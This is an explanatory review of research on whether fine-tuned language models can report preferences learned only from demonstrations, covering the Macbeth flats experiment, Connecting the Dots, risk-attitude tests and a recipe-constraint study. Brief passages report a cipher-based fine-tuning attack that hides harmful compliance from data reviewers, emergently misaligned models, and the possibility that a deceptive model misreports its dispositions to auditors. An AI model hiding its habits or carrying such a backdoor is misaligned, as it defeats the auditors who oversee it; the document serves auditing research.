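# Whether language models can state preferences they learned only from examples

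## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies and researchers often train a finished model further, sometimes using only examples of choices. The examples follow a rule that is never written out in them. Researchers can then test whether the model can state the rule when asked.

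In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose flats on behalf of Macbeth. Each training example described two flats by the same five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height, and showed which one Macbeth would choose. After training a model on fifty such pairs, the experimenters asked it in a new conversation how heavily ceiling height counts, on a scale from −100 to 100. Training examples that show the chosen option but never the rule behind the choice are called demonstrations.

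A preference, in this setting, is a rule for choosing: given two options, it settles which one wins. Nothing about wanting or enjoying comes with the word. The model need not care about ceilings, and it isn't even choosing for itself. (The characters keep different kinds of choice apart during training. They also avoid a snag, which is that developers train many chat models to deny having preferences of their own.)

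Macbeth's rule is a weighted sum. Every attribute has an attribute weight, which is how much that feature counts for or against an option. The rule multiplies each attribute's value by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flat with the higher total:

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that metres of ceiling and square metres of floor are comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that floor area has a weight of +20, ceiling height −70 and natural light +45, and that the two flats are equal on everything else. Flat A is larger than flat B by half the range that floor areas cover. Its ceilings are higher by four tenths of their range, and it is a little darker, by one tenth. The difference in score is 20 × 0.5 − 70 × 0.4 − 45 × 0.1 = −22.5, so Macbeth takes flat B,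 the small one with the low ceilings.

A single choice reveals little about the weights behind it, because it shows only that one weighted sum was positive, and many sets of weights would give that result. Narrowing them down takes a series of choices between varied pairs. Even an endless series would not fix the weights' absolute size, because doubling every weight leaves every choice unchanged. Demonstrations can teach the sign of each weight and the proportions between them, for example that a high ceiling counts against a flat three and a half times as much as floor area counts for it.

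### Fine-tuning and the fresh context

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to give a model these demonstrations. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's parameters to make the demonstrated answers more probable, typically using thousands of examples or more. Experimenters can then discard the examples, because whatever the model learned from them is in its parameters. The second is to put the demonstrations in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. This leaves the parameters unchanged, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the conversation.

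(Machine-learning papers often call the parameters "weights" as well, which invites confusion. An attribute weight describes how choices come out. No single parameter has to contain it.)

Suppose the fifty demonstrations are still in the prompt when the model is asked about ceilings. The model could work out from them that Macbeth keeps turning down high ceilings and answer correctly, but so could anyone else who read them. A correct answer would show some skill at finding patterns in text, but it would not show what the model had learned in training. The model's own earlier choices cause the same problem. If it has just picked ten flats in the same conversation, it can infer its preferences from the transcript, much as an observer would.

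The model is therefore questioned in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains neither the demonstrations nor any of its earlier choices. Plunkett and colleagues' prompt shows a new pair of options in the same layout as the choice task, but the instruction above the pair is to report five numbers without giving a decision. The pair is there to put the model in the position of making a choice. The model must not give its decision because, if it wrote that down first, it could reason backwards from it to the numbers.

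A model could also get the right answer through common sense. Most people like high ceilings, so a model trained on a lot of writing about property could guess that Macbeth does too, without having learned anything about him. Plunkett and colleagues therefore drew every weight at random between −100 and +100, which makes Macbeth as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.

The general ability in question is out-of-context reasoning, which means using information inferred from training data when none of that data is in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) studies cases where a model has to combine information from many separate training examples. In one task, the experimenters fine-tune a model on distances between familiar cities and an unknown "City 50337", then ask it what City 50337 is. No training document mentions Paris, but together the documents imply that City 50337 is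 Paris. The flats example has the same structure. The important difference is that the weight on ceiling height is also, after training, a fact about the model, whereas the identity of City 50337 is only a fact about the world.

Even in a fresh context, the model might silently recall demonstrations it memorised in training and draw on them while composing its answer. *Connecting the Dots* offers indirect evidence against this. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, did worse with up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on such documents. If it couldn't find the pattern with the documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to have found it by recalling them while answering, so the inference probably happened during training. This argument is reasonable but limited. The researchers chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do, and they did not let the model reason in writing.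 In preliminary runs, the stronger GPT-4 was already better at using documents in the prompt, and the argument gets weaker as models improve at this.

### Target, learned and reported weights

So far, "weights" has referred to several things that need separate names. The target weights are the ones the experimenters picked and used to generate the demonstrations. If Macbeth's target weight for ceiling height is −70, the experimenters know that exact number in advance, though it never appears in the training data.

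The learned weights are the ones the model goes by after fine-tuning, and the experimenters have to estimate them. They give the model new pairs of flats, each in its own conversation, and record what it picks. Then they fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for explaining either-or outcomes. Leaving out a constant term, it has the form

$$P(\text{model picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 d_1 + \dots + \beta_5 d_5)}}$$

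Here $d_i$ is the difference between flat A and flat B on attribute $i$, divided by the range of that attribute. The learned weights are the values of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_5$ that best fit the recorded choices. They summarise the model's observed behaviour. Nobody has found a number for ceiling height inside the network, and there may not be one.

The reported weights are simply what the model answers when asked, in a fresh context, how heavily it counts each attribute.

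Comparing the learned weights with the target weights shows whether the model learned the rule. Comparing the reported weights with the target weights shows whether it can state the rule that generated the demonstrations, and comparing the reported weights with the learned weights shows whether it describes its own choices correctly. The last two comparisons are easy to confuse, and they give nearly the same result after good training because the learned weights are then close to the targets. The results differ when training only half succeeds. For example, the target for ceiling height might be −70, but an older preference for high ceilings survives the fine-tuning and the model's choices correspond to −30. If the model then reports −70, it states the rule in its training data correctly but misdescribes itself, while a report of −30 would describe it correctly but fail a test on the training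 data.

Plunkett and colleagues measure the accuracy of a report by comparing the reported weights with the learned ones, which is the right choice for a claim about self-description. They express the match as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of values rise and fall together along a perfectly straight line and near 0 when neither helps to predict the other in this way. The measure has to ignore scale, because the regression and the −100 to 100 answers use different units and choices mostly reveal the weights' proportions. As a result, a model that exaggerated all its weights by the same factor would score just as well.

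This comparison needs no target, so it can also be used when nobody knows what rule to expect. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which the language model names one attribute as the basis for its decision and the researchers check whether it matches the attribute that a statistical model of its choices identifies.

### Activations, steering vectors and adapters

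Some of the evidence comes from inside the network. A language model works in layers, and as it processes a text, each layer receives lists of numbers, called activations, from the one before and adds to them. The model computes new activations for every prompt, using parameters that are fixed once training ends. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at some layer to change what the model does without changing its parameters. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) made one by running the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracting the activations of the second from those of the first, and multiplying the difference by a chosen strength.

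An adapter does add parameters, but few. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common form of adapter, also called LoRA, in which training leaves an original matrix of parameters $W_0$ frozen and adjusts only a small addition to it, so that an input $x$ yields $W_0x + BAx$. The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, where $r$, the rank, can be as low as 1 or 2. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, a rank of 2 means 49,152 trainable numbers beside about 151 million frozen ones. At rank 1, the adapter is close to a steering vector, because $B$ is a single column and the adapter can only add a multiple of that one direction, with the input determining the multiple.

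### Why the answer matters

Fine-tuning can give a model habits that nobody intended, or that someone intended and hid. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that models would be far easier to audit if they could describe what they had picked up. Asking a model takes a few lines of text, while testing it on every kind of input that might trigger a bad habit takes far more work. Reading the training data doesn't always help either. Shenoy and colleagues reconstruct an attack in which someone fine-tunes a model to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. Every training example is either innocent or encrypted, so a reviewer could read them all and find nothing wrong.

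The experiments with flats and ceilings prepare for cases like that one. The experimenters set the target weights and can measure the learned ones, so they can check whether the model's answer is right. An auditor looking for an unknown habit can't do this, and so has to know beforehand how far to trust such answers.

Results so far are mixed. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, want a tool that shows what a model actually learned, and they found that the closest existing method made some models consistently report the wrong behaviour. Two other papers concern models that became broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), the models' descriptions of themselves changed along with separate measurements of how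 harmful they were. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) finds that models' self-descriptions can fail to match their behaviour, depending on the subject matter of the fine-tuning.

A model may describe a habit accurately because it has some access to its own workings, or because fine-tuning stored a description of the habit alongside the habit itself. Plunkett and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct. A model capable of strategic deception might also misreport dispositions it could describe correctly, especially those an auditor most wants to know about, so *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* recommends asking models about themselves only as a supplement to tests of behaviour.

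## Stating a learned rule in words

The Macbeth experiment builds on *Connecting the Dots*, the study in which models inferred that "City 50337" was Paris. Its researchers wanted to know whether censoring training data would keep a model from learning dangerous facts. A developer can delete every document that states such a fact, but hints remain in other documents, and the model might piece them together. To test this, the researchers needed a fact that they controlled, that no training document stated, and that they could ask about afterwards.

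Earlier experiments tested whether a model could act on a description it had learned, whereas *Connecting the Dots* tests whether a model can produce the description after learning from instances. In one of the earlier experiments, by Berglund and colleagues, a model learned from descriptions that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and then replied in German when prompted as Pangolin (described by Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*).

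### Cities, functions and coins

In the paper's notation, $z$ is the hidden value. One function, $\varphi_T$, turns it into training documents, and another, $\varphi_E$, turns it into test questions:

$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

The experimenters fine-tune a model on the documents $d_1$ to $d_n$, then ask it the questions $Q$ in a fresh context. The questions must differ in form from the documents, so that the model can't answer by continuing what it practised. They must also depend on $z$, so that a model does well only if it has learned $z$. For Macbeth, $z$ is his list of five weights, $\varphi_T$ produces the choices between flats, and $\varphi_E$ produces the request for five numbers. Some questions ask for $z$ directly, while others, such as what people commonly eat in City 50337, require it as an intermediate step.

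In the Locations task, the researchers replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with code numbers. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 examples that gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city could reveal the answer, and the distances contained random errors of up to 200 km. When asked directly, the models named the right city 56% of the time. It helped that the prompt told them the codes stood for real cities. The cities' fame also helped, because a model's answer depends on what it found likely before fine-tuning as well as on the evidence in its training examples. When the hidden city was Ankara, for example, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul.

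In the Functions task, the hidden values are 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as $x + 14$, $3x + 2$ and the remainder after division by 2, each with a meaningless six-letter name. A typical document is a few lines of Python code that apply one function to a whole number and show the result. For example, kwoats divides by four and rounds down, so a document might show that kwoats(−75) is −19. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 96,000 documents, none of which contained a definition. About half were like this one, and half showed some of the functions in combination. The researchers then asked the model, in effect, what function kwoats computes, and ran the code it wrote in reply to check whether the answer was right.

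The fine-tuned models could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, though they struggled with ones like $3x + 2$. They could also give an input that would produce a stated output. Their accuracy varied between functions in ways that nobody has explained. They defined $x - 1$ correctly about 65% of the time but $x + 5$ almost never. For $x + 5$ they often wrote $x + 1$, $x + 2$ or $x + 3$, so they had apparently learned only that the function adds a small number. Familiarity can't fully explain the differences, because in a separate run with large constants GPT-3.5 correctly defined $x + 883$, which is not a common function.

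Each document in the Coins task shows the outcome of one flip of one of four coins. Two coins are fair, one favours heads, and one favours tails equally strongly. The biased coins landed on their favoured side with probability 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the rest. Even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to tell a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin nine times out of ten, so a model can only succeed by combining evidence from many documents. When the researchers asked which of the two biases a coin had, every model leaned towards 0.8, so the preferred answers alone did not show which bias a model had trained on. But the models that had trained on 0.8 leaned more strongly. Using only the strength of this leaning, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models into the two groups.

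### The shuffled-name baseline

A fine-tuned model that correctly defines a function as $x + 14$ may have learned the function, or it may give that answer for every function. Comparing it with the original model doesn't distinguish these cases, because models that haven't been fine-tuned often refuse to define an unfamiliar function. A model that always answers $x + 14$ would therefore often score higher than the original on this question.

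*Connecting the Dots* therefore shuffles the names. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the model gives the definition of function $i$ when asked about the name of function $j$. The model's score is the average of the 19 matched cases, $p_{11}$ to $p_{19,19}$. The baseline averages over all pairings of definitions and names:

$$\text{baseline} = \frac{1}{19^2} \sum_{j=1}^{19} \sum_{i=1}^{19} p_{ij}$$

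If the model always answers with one of the 19 definitions, the probabilities for each name add up to 1. The double sum is then 19, and the baseline is 19/361, or 1/19 (about 5.3%), whichever definitions the model favours. A model that always answered $x + 14$ would also score 1/19. To beat the baseline, a model has to match the right definition to the right name.

The baseline is a little easier to beat in practice, for two reasons. It drops below 1/19 when the model gives an answer that isn't on the list. The researchers also drew the shuffled prompts only from the other functions' names, so the baseline is $(1-a)/18$ for a model that always names one of the 19 functions and is right a share $a$ of the time. This equals 1/19 for a pure guesser and is lower for a model that does better than guessing. Neither effect could account for a score of 65%.

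### The same documents in the prompt

To compare fine-tuning with prompting, the researchers put 10, 100 or 200 training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, chosen for their relevance to each question. Increasing the number from 10 to 200 barely helped. The prompted model did no better than the baselines in Locations and Coins. It beat them in Functions but generally did worse than the fine-tuned models.

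Fine-tuning used far more data than the prompt, up to 32,000 relevant documents in one task, but this doesn't fully explain the Coins result. The researchers calculated that an ideal statistician could distinguish coin biases of 0.7 and 0.8 with 95% reliability from 200 flips, so the prompt contained enough information and GPT-3.5 failed to extract it.

The ban on written reasoning probably mattered, because a model that could keep a running tally of heads and tails should find Coins easy. The researchers also did not try to find better prompts. When they gave the newer GPT-4o the Locations documents in its prompt, it did better than GPT-3.5 but still fell short of fine-tuning. *Connecting the Dots* rightly disclaims any general ranking of the two methods. The comparison does show that these problems were hard for the models of the time.

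### From facts to preferences

The hidden values so far are facts about the world, not preferences of the model. Coins comes closest to an exception. The models exaggerated the biases in their training data, so that for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time they predicted heads with a probability above 90%. A model could therefore report either the coin's bias or its own tendency to predict heads, which is the same distinction as between target and learned weights. To see whether the models were describing their own tendencies, the researchers rescored some of the answers against the learned biases. The result was inconclusive, since for one type of question the scores fell for GPT-3.5 and rose for GPT-4.

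A name such as "City 50337" also gives the model a label to attach the hidden value to, and a preference may not have one. The Mixture of Functions task tests models without such a label. The researchers trained each model on outputs from two of five possible functions, without naming the functions or mentioning that there were two. The models learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, they did poorly, although better than the baseline.

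In 2025, Betley and colleagues extended this research to preferences with a test of attitudes to risk, which several later papers describe or repeat. According to Wang and colleagues, each training example offers a risky option and a safe one in an invented scenario, and the model learns to choose the same kind every time. Nothing in the example labels either option as risky. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed one.

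The model answers the questions in a fresh context. Bozoukov and colleagues quote one, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", with instructions to answer in a single word and avoid euphemisms. In another, the model is told that fine-tuning has given it a particular way of choosing between lotteries and must say what that way is. In a third, it must give a number between 0 (completely risk-averse) and 100 (completely risk-seeking). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a more open question, about the model's predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, and the answer "Risk-seeking".

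Models do well on this test. Plunkett and colleagues summarise the original result as "significant accuracy". Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and classified all its answers as self-aware, even when they trained only a tiny adapter.

Researchers agree less about what the success means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes it to require privileged access, meaning that the system knows something about itself that an equally informed outsider does not. Plunkett and colleagues allow that training may instead have stored a self-description alongside the habit. The claim of privileged access looks premature on the evidence of the risk test alone, because the test requires so little of the model.

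### How much an answer reveals

Information theory measures this in bits. Picking one of $N$ equally likely alternatives takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so picking one of two takes one bit. The figures below follow from the number of alternatives in each test.

| What the answer has to settle | Alternatives | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk or safety | 2 | 1 |
| A coin's bias, 0.7 or 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| One of the five hidden cities | 5 | 2.3 |
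| Two unnamed functions out of five | 10 | 3.3 |
| One of the 19 functions | 19 | 4.2 |

A model reaches these upper limits only if it never makes a mistake. In Locations, 44% of answers were wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the other four cities, a single answer would carry about 0.45 bits, less than an error-free answer about risk.

The rating from 0 to 100 has 101 possible answers and could in principle convey 6.7 bits, but it conveys at most one bit when the experimenters have made only two kinds of model, one trained on risky choices and one on safe choices, because it can only show which kind of model gave it. To test whether ratings can convey more, they would have to train models with different appetites for risk, such as one that gambles only when the average payoff is at least 20% above the sure amount and another that requires 50%, and check whether the ratings differ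 accordingly. If every model has been trained on risky choices, the rating doesn't convey even one bit, because "risk" is always the right answer. Only a comparison with an untrained model would then be informative.

Ten correct answers to two-way questions rule out luck, because a model that guesses will get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. They don't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut gives the right answer every time.

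In one such shortcut, fine-tuning only makes the model more likely to produce "risk" and related words in any context. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model favours the answer "safety" over "risk" by nine to one (an invented figure). A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores to probabilities through an exponential. If fine-tuning adds 4 to the score of "risk", the odds of "risk" against "safety" rise from 1/9 to $e^4/9$, about six to one, and the model now answers "risk" 86% of the time. It would also tend to call itself risk-seeking, and might well give itself a high rating, because the question describes 100 as completely risk-seeking. None of this requires the model to represent anything about its own choices.

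A general pull of this kind is plausible. When Wang and colleagues looked at what an adapter had added to a model trained on safe choices, the words closest to it included "cautious" and "lowering", along with the apparently unrelated "clarinet". A simple question, such as "Which do you avoid: risk or safety?", would expose the pull, because a model with only a pull towards "risk" would wrongly answer "risk". None of the three sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues print for the risk test has this form.

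In Functions, by contrast, a bias towards any one answer barely helps a model. A model that leans towards $x + 14$ gets one name right and 18 wrong, and comparison with the shuffled-name baseline exposes the bias. The number of different answers the same model has to give therefore matters more than the number of questions. Plunkett and colleagues use a hundred characters with different random weights, which makes their test much harder to pass by accident.

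Wang and colleagues also repeated a harder version of the risk test, in which the model learns to take risks only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Their model, Gemma 3 12B, learned this conditional behaviour almost perfectly, but it scored worse than the untrained model when asked about it, and worse than Betley and colleagues had reported for their model. This fits the idea of a general pull, which cannot represent a condition. However, the failure has other possible causes, and the result comes from only one model.

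What a language model says about its attitude to risk can also change without a change in its behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) added steering vectors to four small open models. It measured self-description with two questionnaires and behaviour with two games, in which the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon to earn more reward at a growing risk of losing it. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking personalities clearly shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but shifted play in none of 40. These models had not learned anything from demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that the risk test measures only what a model says.

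In the same experiment, vectors made from the models' own risky and cautious choices strongly affected play but hardly changed questionnaire answers. This is a puzzle for the shortcut account, because it suggests that choices and talk are largely separate, yet fine-tuning on choices changes what the models say. The variety of the training may explain this. Each vector came from a single game and kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, whereas the demonstrations in the risk test cover many scenarios, with risk as the common element.

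Another weakness of broad questions is that a model can answer them from a general idea of what AI systems are like. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's behaviour with a score of 0.35. In the risk test, this mainly affects models trained on safe choices. Such a model could correctly answer "safety" because AI assistants are usually cautious, without having learned anything.

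### Descriptions written from samples in the prompt

A writing assistant may try to put into words how its user likes emails to sound. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) describes PROSE, a system that infers such preferences without fine-tuning. A language model reads a sample of the user's writing, drafts a description of the user's preferences, and writes its own version of the text from that description. It then compares the two texts and revises the description, up to five times. Finally, it splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", checks each part against earlier samples, and drops those that the samples don't support.

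This task differs from the risk test, although both end with a preference stated in words. Here the model describes the user, and the evidence is available to it throughout.

The task remains hard. PROSE's descriptions averaged 1.49 across four models on a five-point scale of similarity to the true preferences, where the true description itself scored 3.87 and no description scored 0. GPT-4o simulated the users, so the true preferences were known exactly. Given a preference for text in the style of a tweet, the models tended to list typical features of tweets, such as emojis for emphasis and one or two hashtags, instead of naming the style. Like GPT-3.5's answer of $x + 2$ for $x + 5$, these descriptions were close to the rule but didn't state it. The samples were also more useful than the description. On a scale from −2 to 2 for how well the finished text matched the user's preferences,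 the assistant averaged 1.37 with only the samples in its prompt, 1.07 with only PROSE's description, and 1.49 with both.

So a model can follow a pattern more closely than it can describe it, even when all the evidence is in its prompt. An inaccurate report after fine-tuning may reflect the same difficulty rather than a lack of access to what the model learned. Researchers could check this by measuring how well the model states the same kind of rule from a prompt. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) has a suitable measure for text games, in which a second model grades the stated rule from 0 to 2 and the researchers separately assess how efficiently the first model plays. The grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

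Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, combined the two kinds of evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin, which speaks German; Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Then they filled the prompt with replies typical of one chatbot, presented as the model's own, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves. German replies made it more likely to call itself Pangolin. But replies with many words beginning with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl than when the prompt contained no replies. The model was better at describing the behaviour, which it could see in the prompt, than at giving the name, which it had to recall from training.

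### Tests on newer models

Wang and colleagues also repeated Functions and Locations on Gemma 3 12B. When they trained adapters in every layer, the model almost completely failed to identify the hidden functions and cities. With an adapter in a single well-chosen layer, it succeeded, even on $3x + 2$, the kind of function GPT-3.5 had trouble with. They suspect that the larger adapters fitted the training examples too closely. If so, a model's failure to state a rule may come as much from how it was trained as from any limit of the model.

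*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* used GPT-4.1, a newer commercial model. The models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning on wrong answers to trivia questions, and as less harmful after further training to undo the effects. The change in both directions is better evidence than a single high rating would be. However, the models were still rating one broad tendency, so the result has the same weakness as the "risk or safety?" question.

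In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) asked for a more specific rule and got a much worse result. The rule was to cook without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Agarwal had Llama 3.1 8B write recipes for 900 dishes, mechanically replaced the five ingredients (olive oil for butter, for instance), and fine-tuned the model on the corrected recipes, which never mentioned a ban. Naming the right five from a list of fifty common ingredients would take 21 bits.

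The model learned to avoid the five banned ingredients. When asked what it would put into a dish it had not trained on, it left out all five 90% of the time, up from 4% before training. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named only 0.16 of the five on average. The untrained model, which had no ban to report, named 0.48, and a version trained by rewarding recipes without the banned ingredients named 0.07.

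Few dishes call for all five ingredients, so a low score was partly to be expected. But the fine-tuned model scored even lower than the untrained model, which Agarwal attributes to the training suppressing the words themselves. In a professional chef's version of the dish, the fine-tuned model included at least one banned ingredient, such as butter or garlic, only 36% of the time, down from 93%. Suppressing the word "garlic" stops a model from giving the right answer even if it has knowledge of its choices. The risk test has the opposite problem, because a pull towards the word "risk" helps a model answer correctly with or without that knowledge.

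Agarwal's experiment covers one small model, and the preprint has a single author. The experiment also tested whether the model could predict its own behavior at all. When asked which ingredients it would personally use in a particular dish, the model predicted its own recipe with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient overall. However, listing a dish's ingredients is already a large part of writing the recipe.

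## Reporting learned weights in numbers

In the risk test and in Agarwal's recipe experiment, training can make the words of the right answer more or less likely. The Macbeth experiment largely avoids this, because the model writes only the letter A or B during training. After training, it has to give five numbers for each of a hundred characters, and about half of those numbers should be negative.

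### From choices to numbers

Plunkett and colleagues ran the experiment on OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They had GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet come up with the characters, something for each to choose, and five numerical attributes for each kind of option, then lightly edited the results by hand. Each character makes only one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between flats, and the fictional spy Jason Bourne chooses between central vacuum systems. In one of Bourne's prompts, option A has 597 air watts of suction, 68 decibels of noise, room for 5 gallons of dirt, a 45-foot hose and 97% filtration. Option B has much stronger suction (926 air watts) and is slightly quieter, but it holds less dirt, has a hose 14 feet shorter and filters slightly less well.

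Each of the hundred characters has five target weights, each drawn uniformly from −100 to 100. The experimenters worked out what each character would choose in fifty different pairs, which gave them 5,000 demonstrations. They fine-tuned each model on the full set for three epochs.

The table shows a worked example of one such choice. The weights for Bourne and the two vacuum systems are invented. Each difference is again a fraction of the attribute's range.

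| Attribute | Weight | Difference, A minus B | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Noise | −40 | 0.2 | −8 |
| Dirt capacity | 10 | −0.4 | −4 |
| Hose reach | −70 | 0.3 | −21 |
| Filtration | 25 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Total | | | 9.5 |

The total is positive, so Bourne chooses option A. Option A is louder, holds less dirt and has a longer hose, which he strongly dislikes, but its extra suction outweighs these drawbacks.

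After training, the experimenters gave the model fifty new pairs for each character and estimated its learned weights from the answers by logistic regression. They also asked the model ten times per character, each time in a fresh context, to report the five weights as numbers. They then compared one learned weight with one reported weight for each of 500 attributes.

### How well the reports matched

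The models learned the rules well. Their learned weights correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. Their reports were less accurate but far better than chance, with correlations between reported and learned weights of .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

If the 500 attributes count as independent observations, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about .47 to .60 for GPT-4o's reports and .43 to .56 for GPT-4o-mini's. These intervals overlap too much to show that the larger model describes itself better. For the match between learned and target weights, the same formula gives .81 to .86 for GPT-4o and .85 to .89 for GPT-4o-mini.

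The experimenters also asked the untrained models for weights. Their answers correlated with the learned weights at .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o-mini, so general knowledge about flats and vacuum cleaners was almost no help. GPT-4o's .10 may still reflect a small real effect. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that common-sense preferences, such as for a larger flat, partly survive the fine-tuning and pull the learned weights away from their targets, in which case common sense would slightly predict the learned weights. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. That share is 1% for the untrained GPT-4o and 29% for the trained one.

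Giving the same five numbers for every character would not help a model either, because its expected correlation would be zero.

With a correlation of .54, GPT-4o's report helps in estimating a learned weight but is too inaccurate to rely on for the size of any single weight. If the learned weights were spread evenly from −100 to 100, the best guess without a report would be zero, which would typically be wrong by 58 points (the standard deviation of such weights). The best possible estimate from GPT-4o's report would typically be wrong by $58\sqrt{1-.54^2}$, or about 49 points.

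Plunkett and colleagues present the result as evidence that models can report "complex, quantitative details" of the processes behind their decisions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) more cautiously lists the experiment among studies of whether models can describe features of their own output distributions, the probabilities of the different answers they might give. This description fits the measurement better because the learned weights only summarise the model's choices between A and B.

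### What choices cannot fix

Dividing all of Bourne's weights by ten, or doubling all of Macbeth's, would leave every choice unchanged. A model could therefore learn the ratios between Bourne's weights perfectly and still have no basis for reporting the weight on suction as 80 rather than 8.

This has little effect when the score is a correlation across all characters. If a model learned every proportion exactly but its learned weights had the same overall size for every character, they would still, by calculation, correlate with the target weights at about .98. The correlation stays high because the overall size of five random weights doesn't vary much between characters.

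The regression has a related problem. Suppose the model follows Bourne's target weights exactly, and the regression has to decide how large the learned weights should be. Let them be $k$ times the target weights. The predicted probability of choosing A in the example is then

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-9.5k}}$$

which is 72% when $k$ is 0.1 and more than 99.9% when $k$ is 1. If the model really does choose A, the larger $k$ fits better. The same holds for every other pair, as long as the model never departs from the rule. Ordinary logistic regression then has no best answer, because still larger weights would always fit slightly better.

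Plunkett and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the regression, which starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible. Their prior for each weight is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps the estimates finite by making very large weights improbable. For a model that chooses without errors, the overall size of the learned weights then depends on the prior, the number of choices and how close those choices were, so it doesn't measure how strongly the character prefers anything.

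Errors in the model's choices make the estimated weights smaller. If the model follows Macbeth's rule consistently but often makes errors on Bourne's, Bourne's estimated weights will be smaller than Macbeth's even if their target weights are the same size. Comparing weights across characters therefore mixes the strength of preferences with the consistency of choices. Comparing weights within one character avoids this, since the same consistency affects all five attributes.

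The regression also assumes that the model adds up weighted differences. In a similar experiment on people, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) instead fitted six possible ways of choosing to each participant. Only 40% of the participants combined graded weights in a sum. The others seemed to use simpler methods, such as deciding by a single attribute, treating all the attributes they cared about as equally important, or counting which option was better on more of them. Fine-tuning a language model on weighted sums encourages it to learn them, but it might learn only an approximation, and the regression would return five plausible numbers either way.

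### Noise from fifty choices

Even if a model does use a weighted sum, fifty choices give only rough estimates of five weights. Close pairs are informative, but in many pairs one option is so much better that any reasonable guess at the weights would predict the choice. Morris and colleagues had each person make 100 choices between options with nine attributes, after simulations showed that they needed about that many to measure one person's weights and method of choosing. That is about as many choices per attribute as in the language-model experiment, though Plunkett and colleagues did not also have to identify the method of choosing.

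Noise in either set of numbers lowers the correlation between them. The standard correction uses each measurement's reliability, which is the share of its variation that comes from real differences and not from noise:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_{L} \times \text{rel}_{R}}$$

Here $\text{rel}_L$ is the reliability of the learned weights and $\text{rel}_R$ is the reliability of the reported weights. If both were .8, for example, a true correlation of .68 would be measured as .54.

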